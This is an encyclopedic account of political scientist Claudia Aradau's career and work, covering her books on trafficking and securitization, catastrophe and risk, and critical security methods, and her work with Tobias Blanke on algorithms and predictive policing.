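# Claudia Aradau: career, books and research on security, data and algorithms

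## Education, the Open University and the first book, to 2008

Claudia Aradau is Professor of International Politics in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. She works in critical security studies, the branch of international relations concerned with how problems and people come to be treated as security matters, and with what political effects. According to King's College London's *Professor Claudia Aradau*, her research has followed what happens to democracy, and to people as political subjects, as security extends into more of life. This includes work on algorithms, because intelligence services and border authorities now use data and machine learning to help decide who deserves suspicion. Her early work, however, concerned women trafficked into prostitution in Europe, and what officials and charities did with them afterwards.

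### Making and unmaking a security problem

During the Cold War, security research mostly dealt with protecting the state from other states' armies. Scholars took threats as given and tried to assess them. From the early 1990s, critical scholars rejected that starting point. They pointed out that somebody has to decide that a matter belongs to security, and that this decision has consequences because it brings in police, secrecy and haste. Browning and McDonald argue that critical security studies is defined by its concern with the politics and ethics of security, but that its leading schools have generally failed to give a convincing account of either.

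One of those schools, the Copenhagen School around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, supplied the term securitization for the process by which an issue is presented and accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. For example, an interior minister might announce that irregular migration endangers the nation's survival and ask for power to detain new arrivals without a court hearing. The school calls this attempt a "securitizing move". The minister has securitized migration once the audience accepts the claim and the minister breaks free of the usual rules, even if the number of migrants has not changed.

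Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the language and practice of security. In the example, migration returns to asylum hearings and labour law, where people can argue about it slowly and ministers can lose votes. Taureck (2006) explains in *Securitization theory and securitization studies* that Wæver generally prefers desecuritization because he regards security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics.

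### Education and the Open University post

Aradau moved from English and French to political science and then to international relations, as she and Blanke (2022) describe in the acknowledgements of *Algorithmic Reason*. They do not name her universities or give dates, and the details of her first degrees remain unconfirmed.

The author's note to Aradau's *Trafficking in Women*, a 2003 article in the journal *Canadian Woman Studies*, describes her as a PhD candidate in the Department of Government and Politics at the Open University, the British distance-learning university. Her research there concerned human trafficking and the practices of security. An article from December 2004 gives the same department as her address but doesn't state her position. The entry *Aradau, Claudia 1976-* in KrimDok, a German library catalogue, lists a 2004 work called "Politics out of security", with no publisher,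 institution or type of work. The title later became the subtitle of her 2008 book. The 2004 work may be her doctoral thesis, since the year and subject would fit, but this is unconfirmed, as are the date of her doctorate and the name of her supervisor.

Aradau was a lecturer at the Open University before she joined King's in 2011, according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. An undated author note at the bookseller Alibris describes her as Lecturer in International Studies at the Open University. The Danish Institute for International Studies also placed her there in its notice on *The Routledge Handbook of Security Studies*, to which she contributed a chapter with Rens van Munster. The year she went from student to staff at the Open University is unconfirmed.

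### How victims become risks

In a short 2003 article, Aradau sets out a mechanism on which much of her argument about trafficking depends. By her account, European authorities in the early 1990s treated trafficking purely as a law enforcement problem, as either illegal migration or organised crime. They classed the women as illegal immigrants, and police quickly deported them. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) opposed this by presenting the women as victims whom states should rescue, because they saw no other way to win them any rights. Feminists then disagreed about whether the label helped. Aradau instead asked what particular kind of victim the anti-trafficking organisations had in mind.

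Part of the answer is pity, which she illustrated with a poster for a 2001 conference of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It showed a body pierced by a sale tag and smeared with blood, and a spectator needs no other information to feel for such a person. But pity is conditional. Willy Bruggeman, deputy director of the European police agency Europol, sorted victims into women who had expected sex work but not slave-like conditions, those whom recruiters had deceived about the job, and those whom traffickers had kidnapped. He counted only the last group as slaves "in the truest sense". Aradau saw in this a hierarchy of innocence, in which a woman who had knowingly migrated to sell sex ranked low. She also took from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek the idea that the good victim is passive. Once the victim acts for her own reasons, the spectator finds something to hold against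 her.

The rest of the answer lies in how organisations assessed risk. They compiled profiles of the women traffickers were likely to recruit. The International Organization for Migration reported that victims were generally young, mostly single and usually poor. Other bodies added violence at home, abandonment, sexual abuse and dysfunctional families. A history like that explains how a woman came to be trafficked, but it also makes her likely to be trafficked again, which would mean another illegal border crossing and more prostitution. So the same facts that mark a woman as "at risk" also mark her as "risky". The European Commission made this link in 2000, when it described help for victims as a way to stop them lapsing into illegal immigration. The help consisted of therapy, vocational retraining and practice in tasks such as keeping a daily schedule or using public transport, followed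 in most cases by return to the country of origin.

According to a footnote, the European Parliament in 1996 described trafficked women from central and eastern Europe as young, well educated and often multilingual. In the documents from a few years later, the typical victim was a damaged person from a bad home. The two descriptions came from different bodies and probably covered different groups of women, so the contrast proves little by itself. Still, it fits the suspicion that descriptions of the women had changed more than the women themselves.

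Aradau worked from policy papers, speeches and websites, which are good evidence of how organisations classified women but much weaker evidence of how the programmes affected them. For the effects, she relied mainly on a Unicef report that most women did not take up the offer of further assistance, which she read as a sign that the programmes did not benefit them. Women could also have refused because they feared traffickers or the police. Her practical advice to take the refusals seriously and stop treating them as a symptom is sound in either case.

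She developed the argument in a 2004 article, "The perverse politics of four-letter words" (listed on King's College London's *Claudia Aradau* page). The four-letter words are "risk" and "pity". She returned to the argument in a filmed interview about migration across the Mediterranean, New Perspectives' *Protect me from What I Want?* (2015), saying that people were approaching the crisis through pity when they should have been thinking about freedom.

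### The desecuritization exchange

In *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), Aradau argued that nobody had properly worked out what it would involve to desecuritize trafficking, the obvious remedy for these effects. The Copenhagen School had good tools for showing how issues are made into threats, but had said far too little about how to reverse the process. She argued that this gap was a political problem before it was an analytical one, because the choice between securitizing and desecuritizing is a choice between an exceptional politics, based on speed and enemies, and a democratic one, based on universal norms and slow procedures.

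Aradau also disagreed with the Welsh School, a strand of critical security studies that grew up around Ken Booth at Aberystwyth. The Welsh School equates emancipation with security, holding that people become free by becoming secure. Aradau saw the two as opposed, because security works by exclusion, which is incompatible with emancipation. She based her alternative on universality and recognition, so that a claim to emancipation would be open to everyone and acknowledged by others.

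The *Journal of International Relations and Development*, which had published the article, ran a forum on it in 2006. Rita Taureck accused Aradau of a category mistake. Securitization theory is about what security does, she argued, while Aradau was asking what it should do, and a theory cannot be faulted for leaving unanswered a question it was not meant to address. Taureck accepted that an analyst who writes about security helps to shape the reality under study, and is political in that sense. But she denied that this matters to the theory, because the political actor decides to securitize and the researcher only traces that decision. She thought moral argument could have a place in a wider field of "securitization studies", subordinate to the theory's findings.

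This seems about half right. A researcher can trace how governments securitized trafficking without taking a view on whether they should have, and Aradau's criticism does not make the theory less useful for that purpose. But she mainly criticized desecuritization, which Wæver recommends as well as describes. It is therefore fair to ask what kind of politics desecuritization leads to, and Taureck herself conceded that he had left the concept under-theorised.

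Andreas Behnke's reply, *No way out* (2006), raised a more fundamental objection. Behnke agreed that any discussion of securitization involves political preferences, but argued that by trying to locate emancipation beyond sovereign authority, exceptional measures and exclusion, Aradau underestimated how far security constitutes politics. One way to put this is that a political community exists by distinguishing itself from whatever endangers it, and even a movement for emancipation has to decide who belongs to it and whom it opposes. If that is correct, politics without security is logically impossible.

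Aradau replied in the same forum with a piece listed in the EconBiz catalogue as "Limits of security, limits of politics? A response". The title refers to the central question of whether politics stops where security stops. Behnke's argument requires every political division to be a security division, which is a strong claim. A trade union, for example, opposes an employer without declaring that the employer threatens its existence. Aradau's 2008 book depends on that kind of conflict being possible.

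The exchange was still drawing comment in 2012, when Roe, in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, credited Aradau's work with largely defining the debate over whether securitization is a bad thing. He divided her case into a claim about process, that extraordinary politics institutionalises fast-track decisions, and a claim about outcome, that it produces enemies. On his reading, she held that both follow necessarily. That is open to challenge, because a government can treat a flood as an emergency, put its measures through parliament and name no human enemy.

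Aradau later took a milder position. In 2004 she had written that security "needs to be struggled against", a phrase Taureck quoted. By 2015, in New Perspectives' *How should we approach security from a critical point of view?*, she was calling for researchers to treat security as a relational practice, neither positive nor negative in itself, and to study how people practise and contest it in specific situations.

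In the year of the forum, Aradau also took part in the c.a.s.e. collective, a group of researchers that included Jef Huysmans and van Munster, who both later became her co-authors. The group published a manifesto, "Critical approaches to security in Europe", and took its name from the initials of the title. King's College London lists the manifesto among her works.

### *Rethinking Trafficking in Women*

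Palgrave Macmillan published *Rethinking Trafficking in Women: Politics out of Security* in February 2008. Aradau (2008) asks what *cannot* be done about trafficking, rather than the usual policy question of what to do about it. She means which political possibilities disappear once trafficking is treated as a security issue. The early chapters examine how trafficking and security each became a particular kind of problem. In a later chapter, "Unmaking security", she discusses the ways out of security that other scholars had proposed, namely desecuritization, emancipation and ethics, before turning to her own.

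Her earlier articles show why she found desecuritization, emancipation and ethics inadequate as ways out of security. Desecuritization returns trafficking to normal politics, where illegal migrants and prostitutes were already seen as a danger, so a woman who stops being a security case may become deportable again. The NGOs had attempted something close to emancipation through security when they made the women's safety the goal, and the women got supervised rehabilitation and a return home. Ethics had once appealed to Aradau. In a 2001 piece that Taureck quotes, she wanted ethical and political concerns to come first in both securitizing and desecuritizing. But an appeal to care for a suffering stranger is strongest while the stranger stays innocent and silent, and pity had been unreliable because it depended on the same condition.

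The later chapters discuss equality, universality and freedom, and Aradau grounds all three in work. Security practices depend on particulars about each woman, such as her childhood and the likelihood that she will be trafficked again. If she demands her wages, or the right to stay because she has a job, her family history has no bearing on the claim. Making it as a worker puts her on an equal footing with other workers, whereas the victim programmes treated her as a special case. The claim is also universal, because any worker could make it. Aradau contrasts freedom with the confinement, retraining and return that came with protection.

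Aradau gave the universality chapter a cautious title, "The politics of (ambiguous) universality", and the caution is justified. A right that belongs to all workers helps only those whom others recognise as workers. Many states do not recognise prostitution as work, and feminists who regard it as a form of violence do not want them to. The argument is even harder to apply to a woman who was kidnapped. She could certainly claim unpaid wages, but that claim seems to leave out much of what her captors did to her. The argument is strongest for the women whom pity served worst, those who had chosen to migrate or to sell sex and then met conditions they had not agreed to.

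Reviewers praised the book in the extracts that the publisher chose for its page. Guillermina Seri, in issue 150 of *Radical Philosophy* (July/August 2008), praised a "complex, multifaceted account" of how security practices touch the bodies of women defined as trafficked. She also credited Aradau with practical as well as theoretical means to "strategize a way out of security". Lene Hansen, in *Cooperation and Conflict*, found the book impressive and ambitious for connecting the study of trafficking to debates about security. Julia O'Connell Davidson, in *Feminist Review* in 2010, singled out the material on NGOs that rescue, return and rehabilitate women. Because the publisher would have left out any objections, the extracts don't show how far the reviewers accepted the argument about work. The warmest praise on the page is from Huysmans, then a senior lecturer at Aradau's own university,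 who called her "one of the most innovative thinkers in security studies today".

Scholars have kept returning to the proposal. *Desecuritising Trafficking in Women for Sexual Exploitation Through a Sex Work Approach?*, a chapter published in 2023, fifteen years after the book, names Aradau in its subtitle, alongside post-anarchism and "whore-walks".

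## Risk, research methods and the move to King's, 2007 to 2019

In 2007, a year before her book on trafficking came out, Aradau turned to counter-terrorism. She wrote about it with Rens van Munster, a political scientist then at the University of Southern Denmark and later at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). Charities had judged trafficked women by what might happen to them next, and counter-terrorism officials made such judgements with much less information.

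### Precaution and the war on terror

Governing through risk means managing people and events by estimating possible future harms and acting on those estimates. Insurance is the standard example. An insurer works out how many accidents a trade produces each year, charges premiums to match and pays the injured. It doesn't need to know who will be injured, and it can accept some accidents as long as the premiums cover the damage.

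The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that this arrangement had broken down. In what he called the risk society, dangers such as global warming are too big to compensate for and too irregular to predict, so the authorities can only pretend to be in control. After 11 September 2001 he included terrorism among these dangers, and several security scholars followed him. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, disagreed, pointing out that governments were collecting an enormous amount of information about the future they supposedly could not control.

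Aradau and van Munster took some of their evidence from the insurance industry. After the attacks, a US official told Congress that insurers considered terrorism uninsurable, and in 2002 Congress passed a law that committed the government to covering part of the losses. The two scholars stressed that the law was temporary, meant to give private firms time to build their own market. Insurers were also passing catastrophe risks on to investors, who could speculate on them without accident statistics. This counts against Beck's claim that private insurance had become obsolete, although an industry that asks for state backing has not shown that terrorism is insurable.

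Aradau and van Munster wanted to know how governments act on terrorism, whether or not anyone can control it. They took from the French theorist François Ewald the idea that insurance fails when the damage is too grave for any payment to repair, or when too little is known to calculate the odds. They called the combination of the two the "double infinity" of risk, and argued that it leads authorities to add precaution to their ordinary calculations.

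The precautionary principle began in German environmental law in the 1970s. In the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A regulator following the principle may restrict a chemical even though tests have found no harm. Applied to terrorism, the principle means that no level of risk is acceptable and that officials plan for the worst case, because they could never repair the damage.

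Precaution also shifts the burden of proof. Aradau and van Munster cited a press report that the evidence against terrorist suspects in Belmarsh, a high-security British prison, included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. A criminal court would require stronger evidence, but under precaution the weakness of the evidence hardly matters because the prisoners must show that they are harmless.

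Tony Blair reasoned similarly when he defended the Iraq war in March 2004. He conceded that intelligence is not hard fact, then asked whether people would rather he acted and turned out to be wrong, or did nothing and hoped for the best. He treated the lack of a known probability as a reason to act, whereas an insurer would want to know the probability before answering.

Precaution also widens surveillance. Profiling picks out suspicious groups, but the British government's report on the London bombings of July 2005 found nothing that had marked out the four bombers beforehand. If anyone might be a terrorist, the logical response is to watch everyone, and Aradau and van Munster interpreted identity cards and biometric checks as part of that response. They thought precaution supplemented older techniques such as profiling, whose racist effects continued.

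This let them connect two rival accounts of security. The Copenhagen School had described security as emergency politics, while the French scholar Didier Bigo had described the daily routines of police and border officials. In the 2007 article, officials routinely collect data until no more is available, and someone then makes a decision despite the gaps.

Aradau and van Munster concluded that most critics of the war on terror attacked the evidence, such as the claims about Iraqi weapons, and that these challenges looked increasingly powerless against leaders who were prepared to act without evidence. This seems too strong, even on their own account. They observed that Blair first relied on the intelligence and only later invoked its uncertainty. He still needed facts, since he had to change his justification when they didn't support it.

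In April 2008 Van Munster, Aradau and Luis Lobo-Guerrero edited a special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue* (PRIO, *Our special issues and guest editors*). In their introduction, *Security, Technologies of Risk, and the Political* (2008), they observed that risk was now everywhere, from natural disasters to finance.

### *Politics of Catastrophe*

The book that followed, *Politics of Catastrophe* (Aradau and Van Munster, 2011), also covers climate change and pandemics. It treats catastrophe as a particular way of governing events that nobody can predict and that may do irreversible damage. Before a government can act on an unknown future, it has to imagine what might happen.

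One way is conjecture, a style of reasoning that they took partly from the historian Carlo Ginzburg. It builds an explanation from details that look insignificant, and it can combine very different kinds of knowledge. Data mining works similarly. A phone call, a rented van and a cancelled lease mean little separately, but an analyst can connect them into a possible plot. The reviewer for *Society and Space* noted that this shifts the standard of knowledge from the probable to the possible and from the true to the plausible. Precaution, which had been central in 2007, was now one of several techniques, alongside prevention, protection and preparedness.

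The other way is to imagine the future. Cold War planners used scenarios and simulations, and the US Department of Homeland Security later brought in science fiction writers. Preparedness exercises go further by having people act the future out.

Aradau and van Munster regarded the sensory experience of emergency exercises as a form of knowledge in its own right. To rehearse a bomb attack on a shopping centre, for example, organisers have to write a script, which turns an unknown attack into a particular bomb on a particular afternoon. Police, ambulance crews and volunteers then perform it. They hear the alarm, step around people lying on the floor and might discover that the stairs are too narrow. Afterwards they have something close to a memory of an event that has not happened, and the organisers have a list of things to fix. Aradau and van Munster also noticed that exercises work through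 pleasure as well as fear, since many resemble theatre.

They saw a political problem in the list of things to fix. In a separate article on counter-terrorism exercises, which DIIS summarises in *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?*, they found that thinking about the future is often reduced to managing space: access, exits, surveillance and movement in crowded places. The shopping centre gets wider stairs and more cameras, but how and why the attack came about is no longer considered. An ambulance service could fairly reply that causes are not its job, so the criticism applies mainly to governments that let rehearsal crowd out other kinds of policy.

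The *Society and Space* reviewer found the book timely and praised it for bringing together areas that scholars usually keep apart. The reviewer mainly complained that Aradau and van Munster should have taken a stronger normative stance. They left readers to judge the ethics of governing catastrophes and did not predict where this kind of government might lead.

The review itself unintentionally supports this complaint. The reviewer thought the book "champions" imaginative knowledge, and discussed simulations largely as a good way to reduce chaos. DIIS's *Politics of Catastrophe* instead describes a critical assessment of what such techniques do, and the publisher promises an alternative politics of catastrophe. The reviewer may have misread the book, but if an attentive reader can take a critique for a recommendation, the authors could probably have made their position plainer.

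### King's and the collaboration with Jef Huysmans

According to the publisher's author note, Aradau was still a lecturer at the Open University when *Politics of Catastrophe* came out, and research director of the securities programme at its Centre for Citizenship, Identities and Governance. She moved to King's the same year. She was a Senior Lecturer in International Relations there in 2013 and, by July 2015, a Reader in International Politics, the British rank just below professor. The World Science Forum listed her as Professor of International Politics in 2019. She must have received the chair between July 2015 and 2019, but the exact year is unconfirmed.

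Jef Huysmans had been her colleague at the Open University, where he directed the same centre. He is best known for work on the securitization of migration, and moved to Queen Mary University of London in January 2016, according to the university's *Professor Jef Huysmans*. Their joint articles include "Mobilising (Global) Democracy", which places mobility between universal rights and the mob, and "Acts of European Citizenship", written with Vicki Squire. The three also wrote "European citizenship unbound" with Rutvica Andrijasevic, which returned to sex work, the subject of Aradau's first book.

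The articles on citizenship use the word "act" in a special sense taken from the political theorist Engin Isin. Most of what people do, such as voting, queuing at passport control or paying taxes, follows a script. An act breaks the script, whether or not anyone accepts the result. A migrant sex worker who demands a right that her host country reserves for its citizens has therefore done something political, even if the country refuses. Aradau's case for trafficked women claiming rights as workers had relied on similar reasoning.

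### How methods help to make the world they study

Aradau and Huysmans next applied the idea of an act to research. They did this through the International Collaboratory on Critical Methods in Security Studies, a network funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Critical scholars had long distrusted talk of method because journals and funders used it to make unorthodox work conform. These scholars preferred to argue about theory and regarded methods as mere tools.

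In *Critical methods in international relations*, Aradau and Huysmans (2014) thought this was a mistake. Drawing on science and technology studies, which examines how scientists produce knowledge in practice, they argued that methods "enact" worlds. A political map, for example, uses lines and colours to show the earth as a set of separate states, and people who plan and govern with such maps help make the earth more like that. They called methods that work this way "devices".

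Their example of crime statistics is more contentious. They claimed that studies of the relation between migration and crime sustain the treatment of migrants as criminals whatever the studies conclude, because the question already links the two. The question does have some such effect, but the answer surely matters too, since people can cite a study that finds no link against a minister who asserts one.

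Methods can also disrupt, and Aradau and Huysmans call those that do "acts". Their example is the feminist scholar Cynthia Enloe, who asks where the women are in accounts of world politics that don't mention them. An economist may treat "cheap labour" as a plain fact about a factory, but Enloe asks about the women who do the work, which makes its cheapness open to dispute. One critic had complained that her work only felt like ethnography. Aradau and Huysmans replied that its political effect mattered more than its form.

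Aradau and Huysmans developed the programme in *Critical Security Methods*, which they edited with Andrew Neal and Nadine Voelkner. In *Introducing critical security methods*, Aradau, Huysmans and colleagues (2014) rejected the usual advice to choose a theory first and then a method that follows from it. They recommended bricolage, which means experimenting with combinations of concepts, methods and material to bring out relations that would otherwise stay hidden. The publisher's description of *Critical Security Methods* lists cases including airports, peasant struggles and kettling, the police tactic of holding a crowd inside a cordon.

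European identity is one of their clearer examples. The European Union measures it with regular surveys, which treat identity as the sum of what individuals feel and know about the EU. A researcher could instead study how people use European rights and institutions in disputes. This would include someone who takes her employer to court under European law but tells a pollster that she feels no attachment to Europe, whose involvement the survey would largely miss.

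The editors also wrote about the "security life of methods". Sociologists use social network analysis to map relationships, and intelligence agencies use it to map suspects' contacts. A scholar who studies the agencies using the same technique is therefore not an outside observer. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the book, and it doesn't depend on the stronger claim that methods bring worlds into being.

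In July 2015 Benjamin Tallis, editor of the journal *New Perspectives*, opened *New Perspectives Interviews with Claudia Aradau* by asking her how and why critical security studies matters in a changing world. In the introduction to *Critical Security Methods*, she and her co-editors had limited the field's task to understanding how security problems came to count as such, rather than solving them.

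### How to judge a finding

If methods help to create what researchers find, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a finding is wrong. Aradau and Huysmans anticipated this objection in the 2014 article, asking whether their position amounted to "anything goes". They said that in one sense it did, but that colleagues, political actors and members of the public all impose criteria on researchers, so in practice not everything goes. This explains why scholars follow standards, but it doesn't help much when the whole community is mistaken.

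Aradau and Huysmans gave a longer answer in *Assembling credibility* (2018), when some commentators were blaming scholars like them for "post-truth" politics. They first looked at how critical researchers back up their claims. Some borrow the standards of mainstream science. Séverine Autesserre, for instance, supported her study of peacebuilding in Congo with more than 330 interviews and fifteen months in the most violent provinces. Others have drawn up separate standards for interpretive work, such as trustworthiness and reflexivity. Aradau and Huysmans worried that any fixed list would exclude experimental work like Elizabeth Dauphinee's *The Politics of Exile*, which rests on the story of one man.

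They proposed to study how knowledge becomes credible. Researchers gather credits, such as prizes and citations, and credentials, meaning recognition by their peers. But much of the process happens outside universities. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina used the term "transepistemic arenas" for settings where scientists and non-scientists decide together what counts as knowledge. The historian Steven Shapin showed that an experiment in seventeenth-century England became believable partly because gentlemen had witnessed it in a gentleman's house. More recently, big data analysis won over businesses and security agencies while many statisticians still had doubts.

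This is a persuasive account of how people come to believe things, but it does not really answer the objection, because a gentleman's word would have lent as much credibility to a false result as to a true one. Aradau and Huysmans did distinguish credence (justified belief) from credulity (unwarranted belief). But they treated both as outcomes of social relations, and someone still has to judge which beliefs are justified. They denied that all claims are equal, but the inequalities they had in mind were again differences in credit and credentials.

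Schindler (2020), in *The task of critique in times of post-truth politics*, argues that critics who treat knowledge as merely a product of power, history and perspective are using their opponents' argument, because that claim has become a core part of present-day ideology. Aradau and Huysmans's position is subtler than this, but Aradau's own research still depends on ordinary fact-checking. The boots at Belmarsh are a telling example only if somebody really held them against a prisoner.

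### Editorial and professional offices

*Assembling credibility* appeared in *Security Dialogue*, the PRIO journal where Aradau held her longest editorial post. According to King's College London, she was associate editor and editor of the journal for a decade, until 2018. She had been an associate editor for four years when PRIO announced that she would become editor for one year from 1 October, while J. Peter Burgess took leave to write. In her editorial *Changes to the editorial team*, she dates the change to autumn 2013 and gives her title as Acting Editor for 2013–2014.

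Her one-year term as editor lasted two years. *New Perspectives* still described her as the editor in July 2015, and Mark Salter took over as acting editor that October, as PRIO noted when it confirmed him in the post. Neither a formal extension nor the reason for one is confirmed, though Burgess did not return to the job and took a chair in Paris. Aradau stayed on as an associate editor and later joined the journal's editorial board. She was also one of the many contributors to *Horizon Scan* (2019), the journal's collection on the next fifty years of critical security studies.

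She also taught on PRIO's doctoral course in research methods for critical security studies. By 2013 she was on the editorial board of *International Political Sociology*, and by 2019 she belonged to the editorial collective of *Radical Philosophy*. King's also lists her on the board of *Politics*. The starting dates of these three roles are unconfirmed. From 2017 to 2019 she chaired the science, technology and art section of the International Studies Association (ISA). By then she had begun to publish with Tobias Blanke on data and algorithms.

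## Work on data and algorithms with Tobias Blanke, 2015 to 2024

Tobias Blanke started in political philosophy, then moved to computer science and later to digital humanities, which uses computing to study culture and society. By 2022 he held a research chair at the University of Amsterdam. Aradau had spent more than a decade studying how institutions classify people as risks, and Blanke knew how to build the kind of software now used for some of that classification. Aradau and Blanke say their different backgrounds allowed them to follow an algorithm step by step.

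### From missing data to big data

Aradau first turned to data through her earliest subject, trafficking. In September 2013 she gave the keynote at a Berlin conference on data protection and anti-trafficking policy. Experts agreed at the time that data on trafficking were poor, and the head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had spoken of a "knowledge crisis". Most experts assumed that better data would produce better policy.

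In *Human trafficking between data and knowledge* (2013), Aradau argued that this assumption treated several different problems as one. If officials think victims and police are ignorant, they pay for awareness campaigns and training. If they think trafficking is hard to see because it is secret, they turn to surveillance, and if they think it changes too fast to predict, they collect statistics and draw up risk profiles. She argued that all of these remedies create non-knowledge, meaning ignorance, error or doubt that institutions produce and use, rather than a gap in information. The people running an awareness campaign, for example, can dismiss what a woman knows about her own situation as ignorance because it doesn't match what experts believe.

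Aradau's best point was that the right to protect personal data doesn't help someone judged by a risk profile that contains nothing personal about them, as may be the case. Such a profile places a person in a category, such as citizens of a country from which many victims come, and a border officer may then treat that person with suspicion. Aradau wanted authorities to reveal how they reason from data. She concluded that knowing more doesn't mean knowing or acting better, which goes too far, since somebody has to count cases to find out whether a policy works.

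The joint articles extended these concerns to computing. In 2015 Aradau and Blanke published an article on big data and security that compared what security agencies claimed for data analysis with what computer scientists knew about its limits. In "Politics of Prediction" they coined the term "betweenness" for the way algorithms derive meaning from the distances between data points. A prediction can then depend on which records lie close together, without a theory of why people commit crimes.

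Their 2018 article "Governing Others" was about anomaly detection, the search for records that don't fit the pattern of the rest. They reused some of it in their book to examine SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that analysed mobile phone records from Pakistan. Intelligence analysts had traditionally started with a known suspect and worked outwards through the people he phoned. With SKYNET, they looked for people who travelled and used phones in similar ways, even if no calls connected them to a suspect. This led them to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have phone records like those of their courier. The NSA's slides listed Zaidan as a member of both Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

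Aradau and Blanke found that the suspect here is an anomaly, someone whose data differ from other people's in small ways, rather than a declared enemy or a known criminal. The consequences of the label are less certain. Zaidan sued the US government, claiming it had put him on a list for drone strikes, and the government replied that it deals with many "potential terrorists" by other means, such as sanctions and no-fly lists.

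In "Acts of Digital Parasitism" (2019), written with Giles Greenway, Aradau and Blanke took apart apps that humanitarian organisations had made for refugees. They found that the organisations were becoming entangled with large technology companies and more dependent on them.

### What "algorithmic reason" means

*Algorithmic Reason: The New Government of Self and Other*, published by Oxford University Press in 2022, opens with the question of why organisations with very different problems all turn to algorithms. The charity Save the Children worked with the Boston Consulting Group on software to predict how long people would remain displaced, which would help it choose between trucking in water and building a pipeline. Police forces use predictions to choose which streets to patrol, and Spotify uses them to choose songs.

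Aradau and Blanke use "algorithmic reason" to mean the shared rationality that makes algorithms seem the answer in all these cases. According to this rationality, algorithms make knowledge more precise and decisions more efficient. It requires datafication, which turns people's lives and actions into digital data that can be stored, exchanged and analysed. "Government" in the subtitle has the broad sense that the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave it, which is any attempt to shape people's behaviour, including one's own. Predictive policing therefore governs both suspects and the officers whose daily routines it rearranges.

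Organisations can believe in the promise of predictive software even when it performs poorly. Researchers reported that Chicago's software for scoring individuals did not work and reached similar conclusions about several other predictive policing programmes, but companies kept selling such products. Aradau and Blanke conclude that showing an algorithm fails is not enough to explain why institutions want it.

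Aradau and Blanke describe the change that algorithms bring to government as distinctive but not a radical rupture. Some scholars fear "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, as an entirely different kind of government. Others, such as the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, emphasise that algorithms amplify old racial hierarchies.

The first part of the book is about rationalities, the ways of reasoning that make up algorithmic reason. One is to break large things into small pieces and recombine them. Aradau and Blanke's example is Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and used the Facebook data of millions of people to target small groups of voters. The other is partitioning, or drawing lines through data to separate, say, suspicious places from the rest.

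The second part, on materializations, describes how this reasoning produces dangerous "others" like Zaidan, powerful platforms and economic value in practice. The value chapter relies on Spotify's patents. Spotify has a limited stock of music, so it looks for new occasions to play it. One patent describes using a phone's sensors to measure a runner's steps and choose songs with a matching tempo, so that the company could sell old songs as a new experience.

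The third part covers interventions, or attempts to control algorithms through ethics, accountability and state regulation. A German law, for example, allows fines of up to €50 million for large social media companies that fail to remove unlawful content. Aradau and Blanke argue that the state speaks for citizens and Facebook for its users, but both overlook the workers who view the content. Three former moderators brought a class action against Facebook over the psychological harm the work had caused them.

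### Dividing up Chicago

Aradau and Blanke's most detailed example is CivicScape, a predictive policing company whose founder had worked for the Chicago police. Most such companies keep their software secret, but CivicScape published its code to answer accusations of bias. The code came without data and was not enough to reproduce the system fully. Aradau and Blanke therefore downloaded the Chicago police's public crime records, which go back to 2001, and rebuilt the process as far as they could.

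The data contained 22 features, such as the type of crime, the city block, the police beat, and the latitude and longitude. A computer can treat each feature as an axis and each crime as a point in a space with many dimensions. With latitude and longitude alone, the space is an ordinary map. The algorithm has to find a boundary that leaves crimes on one side and everything else on the other.

Aradau and Blanke first counted the recorded crimes at each location, which gave a heat map with three hotspots. They then trained a decision tree, a program that sorts points by a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test might be whether a place lies north of a certain latitude and, if it does, the next might be whether it lies west of a certain longitude. Each test divides the map with a straight line. They applied the tree to every location in Chicago, including places where the police had recorded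 no crimes. Its accuracy was below 80%. It found two of the three hotspots, missed the one in the inner city and marked potential new ones in a corner of the map.

They then compared a decision tree with a neural network, which adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. They used 150 simulated points because the real crimes overlapped too much to plot readably. The tree marked scattered patches as high-crime areas, while the network joined its patches together and drew a more complicated boundary. CivicScape had used 100 neural networks for violent crime in Chicago, so its boundaries would have been even harder to follow.

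After producing more than 100 such partitions, Aradau and Blanke found it harder to tell what they had decided and what the algorithms had produced. They concluded that an algorithmic decision is spread over many small steps, such as choosing the records, the features and the way to measure distance, none of which looks like a decision about whom to police. They compared this to an argument by the philosopher Günther Anders, who corresponded with one of the Hiroshima pilots. Anders thought modern industry divides work so finely that the people involved can no longer imagine what they are helping to do.

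Aradau and Blanke also concluded that such systems do more than repeat old bias. The bias is there, since their list of Chicago crimes left out white-collar crime, and where the police record a drug offence depends partly on where they choose to look. But an algorithm can also cast suspicion on a place that has no record, and CivicScape could redraw its boundaries daily or even hourly.

The experiment shows convincingly that the boundary depends on the method, but it is weaker evidence about real policing because the new hotspots came from a simple model and may be mistakes. Even mistaken hotspots, however, could lead to real patrols. Aradau and Blanke report that their best model was more than 85% accurate, but they explain elsewhere in the book why such figures can mislead. In a crowd of 10,000 people that includes ten thieves, a program that labels everyone innocent is 99.9% accurate.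 Judging the 85% figure would require knowing how many of the locations had crimes.

The idea that decisions are dispersed also has limits. Los Angeles gave up predictive policing when money was tight and after a long campaign by residents, so somebody there evidently had the power to decide.

### Ethics, friction and refusal

Aradau and Blanke criticise AI ethics on the basis that it makes little sense to rely on engineers' good intentions if nobody fully controls the result. The European Commission's expert group, a large engineers' association and Google all issued principles, many of them very general. It is unclear, for example, what "Do no harm!" would require of a drone pilot. Aradau and Blanke object above all to the assumption that algorithms are "mouldable at will", so that ethical engineers would make ethical tools. They add that such guidelines leave moral choices to engineers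 and give no say to the people most affected by the algorithms. Announcing a consensus on values then pre-empts a debate that these people might have wanted.

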